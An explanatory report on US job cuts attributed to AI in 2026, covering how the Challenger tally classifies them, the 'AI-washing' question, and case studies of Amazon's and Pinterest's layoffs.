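# "AI-washing" and the layoffs companies blamed on AI in 2026

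## How job cuts blamed on AI are counted

Most national figures for US layoffs blamed on AI come from the monthly Challenger report. Its publisher, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The report's totals of announced job cuts go back to 1989, and in 2023 it began a separate tally of cuts for which the employer named AI as a reason. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), this tally reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut. The tally alone therefore cannot distinguish jobs that software has taken over from AI-washing, in which an employer blames AI for cuts made mainly for other reasons or before any AI system can do the work.

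### From announcement to entry

The firm's researchers start from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. In its guide to the report, the exchange operator CME Group (2026) points to mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Those departments receive WARN notices, which larger employers must file before a mass layoff. The notices are better evidence of how many jobs are being cut and where than of why, although New York's form now has a checkbox for automation.

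The count includes dismissals, open positions that employers eliminate and planned hires that they cancel (CME Group, 2025), so a cut does not always mean that someone loses a job. Challenger, Gray & Christmas also counts people who accept early retirement or a buyout. Voluntary severance and buyouts made up 9,295 of the cuts announced in April 2026, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month.

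The researchers then assign each cut to an industry and a state. They use the state where the company has its headquarters unless the announcement names a site, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull Ends* (2025). A plan to cut jobs at plants in several states or countries may therefore appear under a single American state.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 28 reasons for the year's job cuts, from bankruptcy to natural disaster. The cuts listed under them add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374, so each cut is counted under one reason, even when the employer gave several. The report gives no rule for choosing among them. This matters for AI, which companies often mention alongside other reasons. For example, chemical companies had announced 4,975 cuts by the end of April 2026. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer,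 named AI as the primary reason they cited, but added that foreign competition was "also at play."

The rows also overlap, because some describe what happened (a closing, a restructuring) and others describe why. If a company shuts a call center because a chatbot now handles the calls, the cut could reasonably go under closing, restructuring, cost-cutting or AI. The choice probably depends on the wording of the press release.

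Layoff announcements can be so ambiguous about AI's role that two careful people could code the same one differently. *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May* (Constantz, 2024) reported that the chief executive of UPS had linked the largest layoffs in the company's history partly to new technologies, including AI. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had made no explicit connection. In the same weeks, the asset manager BlackRock announced about 600 dismissals in a memo that emphasized technologies "poised to transform our industry" but did not give them as the reason for the cuts.

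### What the AI category includes

The AI category dates from May 2023. As Constantz described it, the firm counts a cut under AI if the technology replaced tasks, or if the employer wanted to free up resources to hire people with AI experience, even if AI replaced none of the work. Dropbox, the file-storage company, let staff go to make room for new hires with AI skills. Chegg, which sells homework help, had a third reason for its cuts, the loss of customers to AI products.

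As technology companies spend more on AI, it has become more important to distinguish between replacing a worker and redirecting that worker's pay. In the April 2026 report, Andy Challenger said these companies were often citing "AI spend and innovation" when they cut jobs. Whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, he said, it was replacing "the money for those roles." The AI row includes both kinds of cut, so it overstates the number of people whose work is now done by AI. The firm doesn't publish separate figures for the two.

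The firm also has a category called "technological update," which covers automation and possibly AI, so its count of AI cuts may be too low. The category is large in some years and hard to interpret. It held 20,000 cuts by the end of May 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025). A month later, the total was still 20,000, and the firm could trace only 75 cuts explicitly to AI (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025). Andy Challenger told reporters at the time that some AI cuts were probably in this category because companies "don't want press on it," HR Dive reported.

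He may have been right, but the row's total barely changed afterwards, ending the year at 20,219. A round 20,000 followed by almost no change looks more like one or two big announcements than many companies quietly disguising AI layoffs. Even if AI caused every one of those cuts, the 2025 total for AI would rise only from 54,836 to 75,055, or from 4.5% of announced cuts to 6.2%.

### Cuts that never enter, and cuts that never happen

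Andy Challenger said in early 2024 that the firm's AI figure, then about 4,600, was "certainly undercounting" the true total. He said any company that mentioned AI could expect weeks of headlines, which most would rather avoid. Johnny Taylor, head of the Society for Human Resource Management, made the same point to Constantz. He said IBM had been harshly criticized for talking openly about pausing hiring for jobs AI might do, and other employers had concluded that they should reduce their workforces without announcing it.

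The easiest way for a company to shrink its workforce without announcing layoffs is to stop hiring, which leaves nothing to count. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced a hiring freeze in December 2023, saying that AI tools had cut the time certain tasks take. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists other reductions that a count of announced layoffs misses, such as a vacancy that a manager never posts or a team that shrinks through attrition, when the employer does not replace people who leave. The Challenger total can include attrition if the company announces the cuts, because it does not distinguish attrition from layoffs. CME Group notes that jobs eliminated in small batches over a long period also go uncounted.

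Counting announced cuts also inflates the figures, because some employers abandon their plans when circumstances change, as CME Group (2026) pointed out in its commentary on the April report. Announced cuts may also be years away. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, said in November 2026 that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. To include a plan like that in a monthly count, someone has to convert the percentage range into a single number of jobs and record it in the month of the announcement, though most of the departures may come in 2028 or 2029.

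These errors run in opposite directions, but nobody knows their size, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They may also have changed over time. The argument for an undercount in 2024 was that companies were afraid to mention AI, but by 2026 many were naming it freely. Some of the increase since then could come from employers being more open about cuts they would once have listed as restructuring, and there is no way to tell from the figures how much.

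### The series since 2023

The table below compares AI-attributed cuts with all announced cuts. Where the firm's monthly figures were missing, one row covers two months and shows the difference between cumulative totals. The 2024 figure is from New Kerala (2026), which uses the Challenger data, and the 2023 figure is what remains of the firm's running total after subtracting the other periods. The March count comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), whose page includes later updates.

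| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (AI counted from May) | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–February 2026 | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June–July 2026 | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
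| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| **2026 to November** | **142,393** | **692,510** | **21%** |

Since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts, employers have cited it for 214,218 cuts. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the Challenger release, gives the exact November figures. They are consistent with two American reports, Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and, for the 28% share, Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which reprints a story from The Hill.

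The number of job cuts blamed on AI has risen steeply from year to year, but the monthly counts are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 75 cuts in the first half of 2025, 10,300 in July, about 7,000 in August and September combined, and 31,039 in October, the month covered by Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). October accounted for 57% of the year's total, while December had 142 cuts. The pattern fits a few large employers each announcing thousands of cuts on a single day, since companies do not adopt and abandon a technology that quickly.

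Technology companies accounted for most of the May 2026 record. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month, they announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons, their highest total since August 2024. Financial technology companies announced another 5,731 and cited AI for most of them. CFi.CN lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that announced large AI-related layoffs during the year. The large announcements then largely stopped, and by October the number of cuts attributed to AI had fallen 97% from its peak.

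November's rebound came from different industries. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for all reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest on record, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). CFi.CN names Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate as examples. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the country with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 in November 2025. Blumenfeld does not tie that jump to a single employer, but it is hard to see what else would produce it. If so, one manufacturer's plan for the rest of the decade accounts for much of the month's total, which newspapers described as a return of AI layoffs.

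Andy Challenger read the same month differently, saying that AI had spread as a stated reason beyond the technology industry to companies "tying AI and automation to long-term plans." That is also a fair reading, because a few announcements can mark a real change in who is using the technology. But they can't establish a change in pace from one month to the next. The year's total deserves more weight than any single month, although April, May and November account for 57% of the 142,393 cuts.

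In January 2026, at least, the firm was more cautious than the press about attributing layoffs to AI. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts that month and UPS up to 30,000, and press coverage linked both to AI. Yet the firm attributed only 7% of January's cuts to AI, according to Latest News Todays' *The job market is off to a rocky start this year*, a repost of an NBC News story. The main reasons were lost contracts, market and economic conditions, and restructuring. Seven percent of January's 108,435 cuts is about 7,600, fewer than either company announced, so the firm cannot have attributed all of either company's cuts to AI.

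### A falling total and a rising share

Employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while the share attributed to AI rose from under 5% to 21%. That rise may partly reflect a change in the total. The 2025 figure included 293,753 cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Without those cuts in the 2026 total, every other reason would make up a larger share even if its own count had not changed.

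AI's share of announced job cuts rose mostly because employers cited AI for more cuts, and partly because total cuts fell. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for that November, and for 160% more in the same months of 2026. Excluding all government cuts, the total fell 22% between those periods, from about 862,700 to 668,700. If AI accounted for none of the government cuts, its share of the rest rose from about 6% to 21%.

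A comparison with 2024, before the federal cuts, is more revealing. Employers announced 722,566 cuts in the first 11 months of that year and 692,510 in the same months of 2026, a difference of 4%. AI-attributed cuts, meanwhile, went from fewer than 13,000 to more than 142,000. So the growth in layoffs blamed on AI has not come with growth in announced layoffs overall. One explanation is relabeling, with companies making the cuts they would have made anyway and giving a new reason. Another is that AI really did displace people in some companies while other causes eased. Employers cited market and economic conditions for 253,206 cuts in 2025 but for only 130,531 in the first ten months of 2026, and either story would produce a drop like that. Even so, it remained the leading reason for the year. AI had been ahead in May, and Lichtenberg reports that market and economic conditions had overtaken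 it by the autumn. In November they accounted for a third of cuts, again more than AI. (Tariffs, which also have a row of their own, accounted for just 7,908 cuts in 2025.)

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The Challenger total for the same period is 193,226. Lichtenberg explains that Goldman's figure also includes only cuts where a company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. Both counts rely on much the same announcements, so they should be similar whether or not the companies' explanations were accurate. If the companies were wrong or evasive about their reasons, both totals are wrong in the same way.

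### Setting the count beside all US layoffs

The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI over 11 months average about 13,000 a month. The Labor Department's monthly survey of job openings, hires, layoffs and quits, known as JOLTS, shows roughly 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month across the country, so the AI-attributed cuts are equivalent to about 0.8% of that total.

This gives a sense of scale and nothing more exact, because the two series measure different things:

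- JOLTS covers separations that happened during the month. The Challenger figures cover plans, some of them years from completion.
- In JOLTS, layoffs and discharges are departures that the employer imposed, including firings for poor performance and the end of seasonal jobs. Challenger's researchers include buyouts, early retirements and positions that nobody held.
- The Labor Department adjusts its headline JOLTS figures for the seasons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not adjust its own, and employers tend to announce more cuts in the first quarter.
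- JOLTS does not ask employers why they let people go, so it contains no AI figure to compare with Challenger's.

Challenger counts only a small part of American layoffs. All announced cuts in 2026 average about 63,000 a month, around 4% of the JOLTS figure. The great majority of layoffs happen at places like restaurants, building sites and small offices, without an announcement large enough to notice. The 21% share therefore does not apply to layoffs in general. It reflects the reasons given by employers big enough to make news, which are also the employers most likely to be buying AI systems and talking to investors about them. AI's true share of all layoffs could also be higher than 0.8%, because a small firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software will not issue a press release.

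Layoff announcements have some value for predicting actual layoffs. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, compared seasonally adjusted quarterly Challenger totals with JOLTS layoffs, leaving out the pandemic. It used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another, not whether one causes the other. Past announcements did improve predictions of layoffs, and the result was significant at the 1% level. The test covered announcements as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the stated reasons are true. Based on this result and the rise in announcements late in 2025, the post predicted that layoffs would increase going into 2026. Announced cuts instead ran below the previous year's in most months. *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) reported that by early December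 new applications for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades.

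## Amazon and cuts made ahead of expected AI gains

Anticipatory layoffs are job cuts that an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work later. Outsiders can't easily check such a decision because they have only a forecast to examine. Amazon is the best-known possible example. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce, and by the end of January 2026 Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts. Amazon mostly gave other reasons for the cuts, so their link to Jassy's prediction is less clear than many headlines suggested.

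### The forecast of June 2025

Jassy made the prediction near the end of a long memo to employees about generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He said it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out," but he expected AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years." He did not say how many jobs would be cut or in which departments.

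Jassy based the prediction largely on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He acknowledged that many of these agents had "yet to be built." Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which he called a small fraction of its eventual total. His examples of AI already in use inside the company were inventory placement, demand forecasting, warehouse robots, the customer service chatbot and product pages. He did not cite any corporate team that had shrunk because of AI.

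### 14,000 cuts, then 16,000

Four months later, on October 28, Amazon announced that it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. In a memo Amazon published, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, described the cuts as a continuation of an effort to remove management layers and bureaucracy. The trade publication CIO Dive noted that they came nearly a year after Jassy ordered the business to reduce its management layers. He gave that order before he made his AI forecast, which is a good reason to take the bureaucracy explanation seriously.

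Galetti brought up AI to explain why a company that was performing well would cut jobs. She called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that it was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly," with fewer layers. Her argument was about keeping up with competitors. She did not write that AI was doing the work of the 14,000 people, or that it soon would. She also mentioned shifting resources to the company's "biggest bets," which presumably included its spending on AI.

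Two days after the announcement, Jassy played down even that connection, telling investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least," according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. He said they weren't really about money either, but about culture, because years of fast growth, much of it during the pandemic, had left the company with too many people and too many layers. His wording left open the possibility that AI would drive later cuts.

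On January 28, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more job cuts. Galetti wrote that many teams had completed their reorganizations in October and others had only now finished. She gave the same reasons as before (layers, ownership and bureaucracy) and did not mention AI. The closest she came was a remark about "a world that's changing faster than ever." She also addressed the worry that Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months, writing that this was "not our plan."

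Together the two rounds covered about 9% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, by CRN's count. Amazon had made a cut of similar size between late 2022 and early 2023, when it eliminated about 27,000 corporate roles. Offices barely used generative AI then, so the size of the later cuts is not in itself evidence that AI caused them. Amazon's finances don't explain the later cuts either, since its quarterly profit had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion.

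The jobs Amazon cut only partly fit the official explanation. According to CRN, the October round included senior program managers, but also principal designers, applied scientists and software engineers. Many scientists and engineers don't manage anyone, so cutting them doesn't remove a layer of management. Those cuts could reflect expected gains from AI coding tools, but could equally reflect canceled projects or ordinary overstaffing.

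Amazon's January layoffs included N. Lee Plumb, the head of "AI enablement" on his team. Plumb told the Associated Press that Amazon had flagged him as one of the top users of its AI coding tool, so he did not lose his job because he was reluctant to use AI. He suggested that a company that was simply bloated could cut staff, credit AI and have a better story for investors. Plumb had no inside knowledge of how Amazon chose which roles to cut, and Amazon did not credit AI for that round. But his layoff seems at odds with Jassy's June memo, in which he told employees that those who embraced AI would be "well-positioned."

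### How the press explained the cuts

Many news reports connected the January cuts to AI more firmly than Galetti had. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported directly under the headline of *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* that Amazon planned to use generative AI "to replace corporate workers." That is a stronger claim than Jassy's forecast of fewer people in some jobs and more in others. The article included his denial much further down. It also linked to an October story whose headline described the first 14,000 cuts as part of an "AI push."

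Other coverage, such as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026), stayed closer to the company's account. Fortune's profile *Beth Galetti* placed her work amid a "workforce upheaval caused by the rise of generative AI." But in the same magazine, Rogelberg's *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI* noted that Jassy had denied any link between the October cuts and AI.

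Reporters had reason to mention AI, since Amazon's chief executive had predicted that it would reduce the workforce. But a reader who saw only the top of these stories could easily have concluded that Amazon gave AI as its reason in January.

The wording of the two memos may also have affected the national count of job cuts attributed to AI. The Challenger report's AI tally for October 2025 was large enough to include Amazon's 14,000 cuts, but its January tally was too small to include all 16,000. The firm does not publish how it classified each company. If it counted the October round under AI, it assigned different reasons to two halves of one reorganization because Galetti mentioned AI in the October memo but not in the January one.

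### What Amazon has done since

Amazon's later rounds have been much smaller. In August 2026 it cut 121 jobs in Washington state. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* that the largest group was in one Bellevue building, where the cuts ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president of legal. In October Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and Britain, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*.

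The October round is the one that most suggests AI played a role. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the teams affected included customer service, support for independent sellers and retail engineering. In June 2025 Jassy had named a rebuilt customer service chatbot and AI tools for sellers among the company's successes. This overlap would be expected if AI were taking over some of the work, but it doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

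On December 1 Amazon laid off hundreds more people, this time mostly in retail and human resources. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) put the total at fewer than 1,000, and *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported that about 300 of the jobs were in the stores team. A spokesperson quoted in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) said Amazon had adjusted team structures to "move fast," and did not mention AI.

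These three rounds come to about 2,100 jobs at most, so Galetti's statement that Amazon did not plan regular broad cuts has roughly held. These cuts alone don't show whether the corporate workforce is still shrinking, because Amazon has also been hiring. Matt Garman, who runs the company's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told Platformer in June 2026 that Amazon was taking on 11,000 interns and new graduates that year (*The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*). He also stood by his view that replacing junior employees with AI was a terrible idea. Hale (2026), in *They come in with an energy and excitement*, compared the 11,000 hires with the 16,000 cuts, but the figures are not really comparable because interns usually stay for a few months, while the cuts eliminated permanent roles.

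Company leaders have become more confident about what AI can do. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Galetti (2026) described writing 100,000 lines of code with AI and promoted a $2.5 billion program to prepare people for the future of work. According to *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest from Huxiu, Jassy went further in an October 2026 podcast interview, saying that the number of people in traditional roles at large companies would keep falling.

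As evidence, Jassy described a project at Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Six engineers rebuilt its core software in 76 days, a job that he said would once have taken 40 people a year. By his figures, that is about one-thirtieth of the labor. But this is one project, chosen by the head of a company that sells AI, and few corporate jobs consist of rebuilding software from scratch. Still, his tone had changed considerably since June 2025, when he found the net effect on jobs hard to predict.

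### Whether "AI-washing" fits

The term "AI-washing" fits some of the coverage of Amazon's cuts better than it fits the company. It requires an employer to attribute a cut to AI, and Amazon did not do so in January. The October memo came closer to this, because Galetti used AI to justify a leaner organization, but within two days Jassy said AI was not the main reason.

Amazon could also have understated AI's role, since companies that talk openly about replacing people with AI attract bad publicity. It left the automation checkbox blank on its mass-layoff notices in New York, but that doesn't settle whether AI played a part. A manager who cuts ten jobs because they expect AI to do the work next year could truthfully say that automation had not replaced anyone.

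The public evidence best fits a mix of motives, so "anticipatory layoff" is at best a partial description. Amazon had been trying to remove layers of management since before Jassy's forecast and had reason to think it had hired too many people. Expecting AI to soon make the remaining staff more productive probably made it easier to cut deeply, but no public statement shows how many of the 30,000 jobs Amazon would have kept without that expectation.

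Unlike Amazon, the computer and printer maker HP put AI, job cuts and expected savings into the same plan. In November 2025 it announced that it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by the end of its 2028 fiscal year as part of a plan to adopt AI across the company. It expected the plan to save about $1 billion a year by then.

HP's planned cuts may also have other causes, since the company was facing higher prices for memory chips. HP announced the cuts three years ahead, but that doesn't mean it will make them before AI is ready. The layoffs will be anticipatory in the full sense only if HP cuts jobs first and hopes the software catches up, rather than waiting to eliminate each job until software can do it.

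### The case for cutting early

In surveys, executives report cutting jobs in anticipation of AI more often than because of what it already does, which suggests they find the practice reasonable. One argument for it is that large companies reorganize slowly. Amazon's teams took up to three months after its October announcement to finish their plans, and the company then gave most affected US employees 90 days to look for another job internally. An employer that starts planning only after AI has delivered gains will keep paying for the old structure for months. Garman told Platformer that even slow-moving industries now think they have perhaps 20 months to prepare for AI, instead of the 20 years they might once have had.

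Supporters of early cuts can also argue that keeping teams at full size slows the adoption of AI. A fully staffed team can keep working as it always has, so its manager has little reason to redesign the work. With fewer people, the team has to find out what the tools can do. Jassy hinted at this in his June memo when he asked employees to work out how to get more done with "scrappier teams."

Some forecasts about AI have been accurate enough to act on. In June 2024, Garman said that most developers might no longer be writing code within 24 months. Two years later, he told Platformer that Amazon had come close. He said most of its engineers no longer wrote code line by line, although people still did most of the work on some types of code.

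### The case against

A company can correctly forecast what AI will do and still misjudge how many people it will need. Garman said that AWS developers were more productive than ever, but that they were spending the time they saved on deciding what to build and on "babysitting deployments", because the systems for releasing software had not caught up with the speed of writing it. A company that had cut its engineers in proportion to the time saved on coding would have had too few people for the rest of the job.

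Forecasts of staffing needs can also be far off. According to GeekWire, Garman said that only six or seven years earlier he had calculated that Amazon would eventually need a million developers, and had considered the shortage of engineers its biggest constraint. With the rise of AI, he no longer thinks so. An executive who is now equally sure of needing far fewer people could be just as wrong.

Jassy himself has pointed out a weakness in the argument that smaller teams adopt AI faster. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, excerpted by Amazon, he wrote that teams often say they don't have time to both run an existing service and rebuild it, which he considered understandable. Cutting such a team leaves it even less time to rebuild. The people who leave may also include those best placed to make the forecast come true, as Plumb's case suggests.

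Companies also book the savings first. Payroll falls on a known date, and executives can report the reduction to investors the same quarter. If the forecast was wrong, the consequences appear later and separately, in such forms as delayed projects, overworked staff, contractors' fees and rehiring. The accounts don't link these to the layoff, so a company that cut too early may look well run for a year or more.

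Severance is the exception, because the company pays it early. Amazon (2025) recorded $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs for the quarter before the October announcement. If all of that was for the 14,000 roles, the average was nearly $130,000 per role. An employer that later has to refill such jobs doesn't recover the severance and also has to pay for recruitment.

A more cautious employer could shrink through attrition instead and see how well AI does the work of those who leave. If 5% of staff left each year, it could reduce its workforce by 9%, Amazon's figure, in just under two years, and it could resume hiring at any point if AI did the work poorly. But the people who quit are rarely the ones whose work AI can do, so the company would have to move others into the empty jobs. That takes some of the same reorganizing that early cuts are supposed to force.

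## Pinterest and cuts made to pay for AI

People can lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. A company that wants to spend more on AI has to find the money, and payroll is one of the few large costs it can reduce quickly. It might lay off part of a sales team to hire machine-learning engineers, or shrink several departments to rent more computing power. Andy Challenger was referring to this kind of cut when he spoke of AI replacing the money for jobs.

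The pressure to cut jobs often comes from a profit target rather than a shortage of cash. Suppose a company has told investors to expect 30 cents of profit on every dollar of sales. If its computing costs rise by 3 cents per dollar of sales, it has to save 3 cents elsewhere to meet that target. The people it lays off may have been doing useful work that software can't do. Their colleagues take on some of it, and the rest goes undone.

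Pinterest, the image-sharing and search company, described its January 2026 layoffs as a transfer of resources to AI. That makes it a good test of the argument that companies cut jobs to pay for AI. The argument depends on whether a company would have kept its staff if AI had cost less, which its accounts can't show even if AI spending rose while payroll shrank.

### What Pinterest announced

Pinterest disclosed a restructuring plan in a securities filing on January 27, 2026. The company would cut "less than 15%" of its workforce, reduce its office space and move resources to "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut 'Less Than 15%' of Staff Amid AI Push*. It also planned to prioritize AI-powered products and change how it sold advertising. Pinterest expected the restructuring to cost $35 million to $45 million before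 tax and to be finished around the end of September.

The company had 5,205 employees at the end of September 2025, so the plan covered fewer than 780 jobs. Some reports, including one from the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026), treated this upper limit as the actual number and put the reduction at about 780 positions. In explaining the cuts, Pinterest did not say that AI could already do the work of the people who were leaving.

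Soon afterwards, Pinterest fired two engineers who had built an internal tool for tracking the layoffs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*). Employees evidently wanted to know more about the cuts than the company had told them. A breakdown by team would also help outsiders, because cuts concentrated in sales would point to a different cause than cuts spread across the company.

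### A weak advertising business

Pinterest had reasons to cut costs that were unrelated to AI. The company makes its money from advertising, and in November 2025 it forecast holiday-quarter revenue below analysts' expectations, according to Bloomberg's *Pinterest Shares Drop on Weak Holiday-Quarter Sales Forecast* (2025). In a statement quoted by Glancy Law, a firm that represents shareholders, Pinterest blamed "pockets of moderating ad spend" among large US retailers whose profits were under pressure from tariffs.

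On the call about those same results, Pinterest told investors it was continuing to "invest in headcount" for AI products and its sales force, according to a transcript from Intrinsic Alpha. It announced the layoffs less than three months later. Its interest in AI had not changed much in that time, but the outlook for advertising had worsened. In February, executives acknowledged that revenue had fallen short of their own expectations and said they were speeding up the sales reorganization to reach a broader range of advertisers, MarketBeat reported.

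Pinterest was also competing with much larger companies. Meta's advertising revenue grew 27% in the second quarter of 2026, to $59.4 billion, about 50 times Pinterest's total revenue. Meta's average price per ad rose 12%, while Pinterest's rose only 1%, according to PPC Land. Investors saw the January cuts as "defensive rather than bold," according to Reuters' *Pinterest forecasts downbeat revenue as it battles for digital ad dollars* (2026).

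That doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Meta and other rivals use AI to target ads, so a company that is losing ground to them may need to spend more on AI because its sales are weak. But in that case the weak sales explain why the money had to come from payroll.

### What the charge implies per job

Dividing the expected charge by 780 jobs gives about $45,000 to $58,000 per job. The true figure could be higher, because fewer than 780 people were to leave, or lower, because the charge also covered giving up office space.

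By the spring Pinterest had raised its estimate to between $59.6 million and $69.6 million, according to Quartr's *Pinterest (PINS) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. That is about $76,000 to $89,000 per job on the same basis. It had recorded $61.4 million by the end of June. Of the $14.3 million recorded in the second quarter, $8 million was for severance and other personnel costs, $4.8 million was for stock awards and $1.6 million was for offices.

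These figures don't show how much Pinterest saves each year. The charge is a one-time cost that depends on how long the employees had worked there and how generous their severance was. A payment of $50,000 could be three months' pay for someone who costs the company $200,000 a year, or six months' pay for someone who costs $100,000. Eliminating 780 of these jobs would save $156 million a year in the first case and $78 million in the second. Any new hires in AI roles would reduce the saving, possibly to nothing, since Pinterest's stated aim was to reallocate resources.

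### What happened after the cuts

By the end of June 2026 Pinterest's headcount was down 6% from the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. That is about 310 jobs if the company still had roughly 5,200 employees at the start of the year. Pinterest either cut far fewer than 780 jobs or hired people while others were leaving. The 6% leaves out employees who joined when Pinterest bought tvScientific, a television advertising company, in February. With them included, Pinterest employed 3% more people than a year earlier.

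Research and development spending rose 25% from a year earlier, to $451 million in the second quarter. Most of the increase was in stock-based pay, which rose by $66.6 million, so it does not by itself show the promised shift to AI. Julia Donnelly, the chief financial officer, said stock-based pay was unusually high across the company that quarter because of the annual cycle of awards and a lower share price, which required Pinterest to issue more shares to keep its pay competitive. In the first quarter, when the layoffs began, research and development spending was $380.8 million, only slightly more than the $364.9 million of the quarter before, according to Google Finance.

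Comparing two broad types of cost gives better evidence for a shift. Operating expenses include the pay of most engineers, salespeople and managers. Cost of revenue is what Pinterest spends on running its service, including the computing power it uses for AI. The table shows how fast each grew from a year earlier, excluding stock-based pay and restructuring charges. The third-quarter 2026 figures are from AlphaSense's *Pinterest Inc Earnings*.

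| Quarter | Operating expenses | Cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +15% | +13% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +16% | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +13% | +25% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +9% | +21% |

Before the layoffs, operating expenses and the cost of running the service grew at similar rates. Afterwards, operating expenses grew more slowly, while the cost of running the service grew faster. Donnelly attributed the second-quarter increase in that cost to more processors for AI and to the tvScientific acquisition.

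The savings from the job cuts are also similar in size to the increase in costs. Cost of revenue in the third quarter was $44 million higher than a year earlier. On the assumptions above, eliminating 780 jobs would save about $20 million to $39 million a quarter, or roughly half to nine-tenths of the increase. If the lasting reduction was closer to 310 jobs, the savings would cover between a sixth and a third.

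But the accounts also show that Pinterest spent just over $2 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2026, partly with borrowed money. Even at $156 million a year, the savings from the layoffs would take about 13 years to reach that amount. Pinterest could have kept the staff and still paid for the AI by accepting lower profits or smaller buybacks. It chose instead to protect its profit margin, and in August it raised its margin target for the year from about 29% to about 30%, by a measure that leaves out stock-based pay.

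AI may also have replaced some work at Pinterest. Donnelly told investors that its engineers submitted 45% more code changes per person each week in July than a year earlier, with little change in the rate of incidents. If its engineers produce that much more code, Pinterest might need fewer of them. However, the number of changes is a poor measure of useful work, and the figure comes from six months after Pinterest announced the layoffs.

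Pinterest had recorded at least 88% of the expected charges by the end of June, so most of the plan was probably complete by then. The sales reorganization may have run past the September deadline, because AlphaSense lists the restructuring of international sales among the main topics of the October results call.

Pinterest's results for the third quarter of 2026 were mixed. It had a record 661 million monthly users, according to Hutchinson's *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3* (2026). FinancialContent's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops 14.2%* (2026) reported that revenue grew 12% to $1.17 billion but missed the company's forecast, and that operating margin fell to 2.6% from 5.6% a year earlier. Part of the shortfall came from Asian retailers that reduced their advertising in Europe, so the results are weak evidence of whether moving money to AI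 was a good decision.

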